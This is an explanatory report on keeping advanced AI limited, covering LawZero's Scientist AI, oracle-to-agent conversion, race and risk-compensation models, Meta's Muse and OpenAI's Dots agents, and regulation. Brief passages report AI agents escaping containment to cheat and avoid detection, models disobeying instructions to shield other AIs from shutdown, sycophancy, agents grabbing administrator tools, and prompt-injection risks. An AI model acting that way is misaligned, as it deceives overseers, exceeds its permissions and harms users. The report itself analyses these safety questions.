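The definition of R groups all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when a random starting process picks the predictors. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

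They expect R to be tiny because the disasters they consider would require a predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, usually across many questions. As a rough illustration, if a predictor had an independent 1% chance of underestimating harm on each of 20 questions, the chance of it doing so on all 20 would be one in 10⁴⁰. But errors often share a cause. In Anthropic's tests, for example, one false belief misled both Mythos 5 and its monitor. Gaps in the data could give even an honest predictor a false belief that makes it wrong on all 20 questions, and the safety case does not cover such mistakes.

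The value of C is even harder to judge. A random network almost never forecasts the weather well, yet training reliably finds networks that do. Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing comparable steers training toward dangerous predictors, since it never rewards predictors for their effects. This argument is plausible, but it does not measure C. They also describe what relabelling the data must achieve but do not provide a finished method.

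LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument addresses only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse, prompt injection, agents that use the predictor, or groups of interacting predictors.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system. There appear to be no published results yet from a working Scientist AI.

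LawZero lists an experiment in which researchers disturbed an existing language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers suggest that a model might use this ability to notice when it is in training. The experiment does not test whether a Scientist AI would be honest.

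Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he plans to start with a rough version that probably won't meet all the mathematical conditions. Using it to check another company's agent could roughly double the computing needed, because somebody has to build two models of similar ability. Bengio expects a checker to need less computing than the agent, since it specialises in predicting harm. But under the 2025 paper's proposal, the checker must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so the reduction may be small.

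The larger difficulty is that a question-answering AI can be turned into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could do this deliberately or by accident. A program repeatedly asks the AI what an agent would do next to reach a goal, carries out the answer and includes the result in the next question. The combined system pursues the goal and acts on the world, even though the AI itself only answers questions.

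LawZero now intends to build an agent in a similar way. Its software would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions accordingly. This would address the demand for agents, which Wiblin, the podcast's host, calls the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI. Armstrong described the same conversion, but in his account the tool proposes it rather than the developers. Bengio believes he can extend the mathematical guarantees to the agent, but the published safety case covers only the predictor.

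Limits on the software that carries out the actions would therefore still matter. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls. If the predictor wrongly rated a bank transfer as harmless, a spending cap could still block it.

### Limiting selected abilities

Developers could also limit what a system knows, rather than its goals or its means of acting. They might train a drug-design model on chemistry and biology but leave out politics, hacking and persuasion. The hope is that AI can deliver much of the benefit of superhuman ability while lacking at least one ability that a catastrophe would require. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a narrow system can be very useful to biologists without any ability to persuade people. If developers are unsure what a system can do, they would also need a reliable way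 to interrupt it before its effects spread.

Arbital's *Limited AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why it is hard to limit a general AI's abilities selectively. Such a system has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so developers cannot simply make one weaker than the other. Particular abilities also often follow from general ones. For example, a system that reads well and reasons about people could learn a lot about persuasion from novels, even if its developers had withheld every sales manual. Greater ability helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent may tend to regain abilities its developers removed.

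A general system might use its reasoning to work out an ability that developers had removed, such as persuasion. This is a strong objection to removing one ability from a general system, but it has much less force against a narrow system like AlphaFold, which has no general reasoning. Narrow systems can still be dangerous, since a model that predicts which molecules are toxic can help people design poisons as well as avoid them. Bengio and colleagues favour narrow systems in some cases but warn that several of them might collude. Narrow systems also cannot do work that spans many fields, which is much of what people want from advanced AI.

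### The evidence from language models

Developers train today's language models to predict text, then to follow instructions and complete tasks. The result supports Arbital's objection. Learning to predict general text gave the models many abilities at once, and developers have mostly tried to control the dangerous ones afterwards. For example, Anthropic's security safeguards restrict how people can use Claude's ability to break into computers but do not remove that ability.

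The same history gives some support to Karnofsky and Bengio. According to the 2025 paper, a model that has only learned to predict text is not goal-directed. Such a model can know a great deal without pursuing any goal, so intelligence and goals are partly separable. But the paper points out that a user can put a goal in the prompt, and the model will then write what a person with that goal would probably write. A simple program that carries out the model's suggestions turns the predictor into an agent. Developers took this step because agents are useful, without needing a model to recommend it.

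Language models also have the weakness that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw in oracles. Many are trained on human ratings, which reward an answer for its effect on the reader. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The 2026 safety case cites research on chatbots giving psychologically vulnerable people unwarranted support for dangerous beliefs or plans, something that requires no tools.

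It is less clear which stage of training produces unwanted goals. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment this year to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. Those agents had been through both stages, so their behaviour alone does not show which one was responsible. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin was more worried about the later training, which explicitly teaches models to pursue goals. Bengio blames both stages, and points to experiments in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. This behaviour might come from imitating people, since rewards for completing tasks do not obviously explain it.

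The answer affects how much of Bengio's proposal is necessary. If the later training causes most of the trouble, a model that has only learned to predict text might already make a fairly safe oracle. If imitation causes much of it, developers would also have to relabel the training data, as LawZero plans to do. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same tools and tasks before and after its later training. They would have to allow for the earlier version being worse at following instructions, since it might behave well only because it fails at the task.

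## Whether competition forces developers to drop the limits

Commercial pressure led developers to turn text predictors into agents, and it could also lead them to remove the limits on those agents. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems confined to giving answers will lose to systems that act, because agents are worth more to their owners and become more capable.

### A person in the loop, and a machine that picks its own lessons

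The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up a process that has several steps. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, and the rest becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Gwern applies this to a trading system in which a human overseer causes half the delay. Faster software can at most double the system's speed, which would put it at a severe disadvantage against rivals without an overseer.

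The pressure to remove human approval grows as the software improves. Suppose a user spends one minute approving each of an agent's tasks.

| Agent's own work | Total with approval | Total without approval | Gain from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 1.1 times as fast |
| 54 seconds | 114 seconds | 54 seconds | 2.1 times as fast |
| 5.4 seconds | 65.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 12 times as fast |

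A minute's delay matters a great deal in trading but very little in ordering groceries. Competition on speed also gives companies a reason to drop a limit only if that limit makes the agent wait. An access token that cannot delete a live database causes no delay, so a company gains no speed by replacing it with a more powerful one.

Gwern argues that a human check can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a program's help, the human players at first chose most of the moves. As the programs improved, teams increasingly lost because the person made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. This fits the evidence on approval fatigue among users of coding agents, and it means some companies will drop human approval because it fails, even if no competitor pressures them to.

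The argument about capability is that a system learns faster if it can choose its own data, computation and experiments. Suppose a program has to find which of 1,024 temperatures is the lowest at which a chemical breaks down. If it picks each experiment itself, it can halve the remaining range each time and finish in ten experiments. If it has to learn from experiments at random temperatures, it typically needs hundreds. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which reached professional level by predicting human players' moves but became superhuman by playing against itself.

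Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. Many office agents switched to administrators' tools after a brief error, which shows that they have not learned this.

The capability argument supports dropping limits only for skills that a model has to learn from the outside world, such as using live websites. AlphaGo generated its own games inside a computer, where a bad move harmed nobody. A developer can similarly let a model choose its experiments in a sandbox and still keep it out of customers' accounts.

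### Barak's reply, and the market of 2026

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that agents are useful and that companies will build them, but he thinks tools and agents will specialise. He argues that the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a model to predict a fixed body of data, because the model can take trillions of training steps without waiting to see the result of any action. He calls the resulting predictor an "intelligence forklift" and estimates that it accounts for 99.9% of the computing that went into a system like GPT-3.5, while the training that turns it into a chatbot or an agent takes very little.

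This accurately describes how companies built the first chatbots, but developers now do far more training in which models act and receive rewards, so the 99.9% figure is probably out of date. Even if the figure were still accurate, it would not make limits easier to keep, because the attachment would cost only about a thousandth as much as the predictor. A cautious company that sold only the predictor would leave its rivals very little work to do.

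Gwern has mostly been right about the economics. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, AI companies are making their systems more agent-like because users want it and investors are excited about it. There is less public evidence on capability. The same page reports that in July 2025 two OpenAI researchers said they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself, but their claim does not show how much the agent's own choices contributed.

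Gwern also acknowledged that law and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop adoption of agents. Utah's restrictions on AI prescribers are one example.

### A race in which caution costs the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers will give up to finish first. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

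Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster rises by ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

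The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The table sets μ to 1 and also uses the paper's formulas for teams that know more.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

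In these examples, the risk rises with more teams, more enmity and more knowledge of where each team stands. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader with a rival close behind has a reason to cut back on safety to stay ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that learning about rivals has opposing effects. For instance, a state that discovers it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

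The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 model by three economists in which each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms enter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a two-player race, in which they had to choose between safe and unsafe development, took more risks when they were losing.

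At least for limits on agents, the weakest assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model is that every cut in safety brings an equal gain in the race. GitHub's Copilot became faster when it had fewer tools, so GitHub would gain nothing in a race by restoring them. The model also assumes a single prize and no customers who might leave after an accident. It fits a rush towards one decisive invention better than it fits competition between companies that sell a new version every few weeks.

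### Why safer technology can leave the risk unchanged

Better safety methods reduce what developers give up by being cautious, but they may not solve the problem. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains why, using a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues. In the model, a company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system, provided no disaster happens. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at every level of performance, but the company may respond by choosing higher performance, a response called risk compensation.

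A simplified, invented version shows how far it can go. A company chooses performance x, each unit of performance adds a to the probability of disaster, and the company earns x if there is no disaster. It therefore maximises

x × (1 − ax)

which is largest when x = 1/(2a). The probability of disaster at that point is 50%, whatever the value of a.

| | Risk per unit of performance | Performance | Probability of disaster |
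|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 5% | 10 | 50% |
| After it, if performance stays the same | 2.5% | 10 | 25% |
| After it, if the company chooses freely | 2.5% | 20 | 50% |
| After it, with performance capped at 12 | 2.5% | 12 | 30% |

The breakthrough doubles performance and leaves the risk unchanged. This example has only one company, and according to Modeling Cooperation, competition often makes the effect stronger. In Trager's model, a breakthrough can even increase the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice. With older technologies such as seat belts, people usually offset only part of the safety gain by taking more risks.

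The last row shows the effect a cap can have. Trager's model has a "performance boundary", a level beyond which more performance costs too much to be worthwhile. Companies at the boundary cannot respond to a breakthrough by raising performance further, so the breakthrough reduces risk. A legal cap would have the same effect. The standards for robot arms work differently because they limit force rather than speed. A factory that adds padding may run its arm faster until the force reaches the limit again, so the factory gains output while the worker's risk stays at the level the standard allows.

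Something similar may be happening with agents. A sandbox makes it safer to leave an agent unsupervised, and people then do so for longer. Nobody seems to have measured how much this reduces the sandbox's protection.

### Muse and Dots

Personal agents are a hard commercial test of these arguments, because the access that makes them useful also makes them dangerous. Meta launched one, Muse, on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over (ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026)). It can order groceries or call customer service for its user. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026)).

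OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, first for subscribers to its more expensive plans. On 2 December, according to Fortune, OpenAI extended them to people paying $20 a month. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) points out that the September launch came less than a day after OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra. Competition therefore did not make OpenAI release a model it considered unsafe, even in the week it answered Meta's product.

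Both agents work without being asked. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a dot that noticed an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. While its user is busy elsewhere, a dot reads the connected apps with read-only tools. This is a sensible use of least privilege, since an agent looking for ways to help does not need to change anything yet. But it can still read a malicious email and bring the email's instructions into later work.

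Muse has more freedom to extend itself. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, describes an agent that works in the background, starts other agents, builds its own tools and edits itself. Meta designed the system on the assumption that Muse may be under attack, and it enforces several limits outside the model:

- Muse runs in an isolated part of a virtual machine that belongs to one user.
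- It never sees the real passwords or keys for the user's accounts.
- All its contact with the outside world goes through a program called Sentinel, which it cannot override.

Meta hides passwords and isolates programs in an agent that competes mainly on what it can do. These limits are strong by the standards of other agents, but users hardly notice them, so Meta loses few customers by keeping them. Meta also pays outsiders up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

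Such limits do less to stop Muse from misjudging what its user wants. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse negotiated a sale on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer the seller's address and arranged a pickup. The seller did not realise anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones the seller had already given. Either way, isolation would not have helped, because sending messages to buyers was part of the job.

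*Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse also launched without its strongest privacy feature, the Confidential VM, which Meta planned to add later in the year. This looks like the trade of safety for speed in the race model, but Chen does not establish that competition was the reason. The missing protection matters more because Muse collects so much data. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that internal instructions have it map users' contacts, including people who do not use Muse.

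Muse reads strangers' messages, holds private data and contacts other people. Meta's Rule of Two allows a system to do all three only with human approval or another reliable check. Sentinel may be such a check, but Meta released Muse to millions of people less than a year after publishing the rule.

OpenAI's limits depend more on the user. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) lists Custom Rules, which let users set their own preferences for what dots may do, and a separate check before a dot acts. In November OpenAI added a wallet that lets dots make purchases. The user approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan, and the merchant receives a payment token instead of the card number (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

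OpenAI already expects to loosen the requirement that users approve each purchase, letting them delegate purchases entirely within limits on spending, categories or time periods that they approve in advance. This step follows from Gwern's economic argument, but it would not necessarily make users less safe. If payment software enforces a $200 monthly ceiling, an attacker can take at most $200 a month, even by fooling the agent every time. A fingerprint check doesn't cap the total loss, and it fails whenever the user approves without reading. The danger is that users will set a high ceiling to avoid interruptions.

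By early December, neither company appeared to have removed any of the enforced limits it launched with. But both products are only a few months old, and OpenAI has already expanded what Dots can do and who can use them.

### Rules, liability, insurers and buyers

Binding rules have preserved limits best where an authority can see the limit and keep violating products off the market. The force limits for robot arms survived a full revision of their standard. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November, and Utah's companies cannot add a drug without the state's signature. But a rule covers only the products it names, so Google and Nuro avoided the 25 mph limit by switching to ordinary cars.

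The United States has no comparable federal rule for agents yet. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. As Transformer describes them, none of the three lists actions that an agent may not take, so companies would still decide whether an agent can spend money or delete files. The sponsors of three state frontier AI laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

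The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability gives developers a reason to add limits without requiring legislators to know which limits are best. It works poorly for disasters whose damages exceed what a company can pay. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. There is little public evidence so far that the threat of lawsuits has preserved a particular limit on an AI agent.

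Insurers have mostly helped by paying for research, such as the pain tests for robot arms and the independent study of Waymo's crashes. An insurer could also charge less to insure an agent with a spending cap. But it would need to know how often capped and uncapped agents cause losses, and hardly anyone publishes those figures.

OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode to organisations before individuals, which suggests that some customers will give up features for security. Most do not yet treat permissions as a priority, according to the survey that Zorz reported. The businesses that agents buy from may have more influence than the developers' customers. Steele reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Meta's Muse from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in November. Amazon probably acted partly to keep shoppers on its own pages, but Meta could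 not remove the block to please its users, because Amazon controls it.

Governments could also pay for safety, for example by giving a cautious developer cheaper computing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that this often helps if the developer is much more cautious than its rivals, but can backfire if it is only somewhat more cautious.

### Agreement among rivals

A company that wants to slow down but fears losing its lead could ask its rivals to slow down too. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's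 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if all slowed down, but slowing down alone is too risky for any of them.

Anthropic made a similar argument in June. According to Dawn, the company said that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint pause. The argument suits a company that would rather not pause, but economic modelling gives it some support.

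*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories, any of which could cause a catastrophe that ruins them all. Each gets the full benefit of arriving first but counts only its own share of the extra danger. In the main scenario, the racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing goes to research, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. If only one followed it, the other two would slow down, but by less than under the shared rule.

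These figures are not forecasts, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then sets the strength of competition to make the laboratories choose that speed. The model cannot reproduce the assumed behaviour if the period is shorter than about 13 months. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In it, making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing on safety, without slowing down, lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%.

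The companies have signed one agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, joined it on 29 September, the day OpenAI launched Dots. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before. The audits could still help with other limits, such as the isolation of test environments.

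Competition law complicates any stronger agreement. Rivals that agree to sell less or improve their products more slowly may break it, even if their reason is safety. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press also reports, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

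Public statements seem to be weak evidence of a secret agreement, but the suit could still make companies' lawyers wary of joint limits. In August Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing, according to Axios. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would meet the "lawful" condition without any agreement among them.

Competing robot manufacturers have long agreed on limits by working with their suppliers to help write safety standards in open committees. This works for limits on a robot's force because an inspector can measure force with a gauge. An AI agent's spending cap or list of permitted tools would also be fairly easy to inspect. The speed of research inside a private laboratory is much harder to check, and by early December no group of AI developers had publicly agreed to a binding limit on it.
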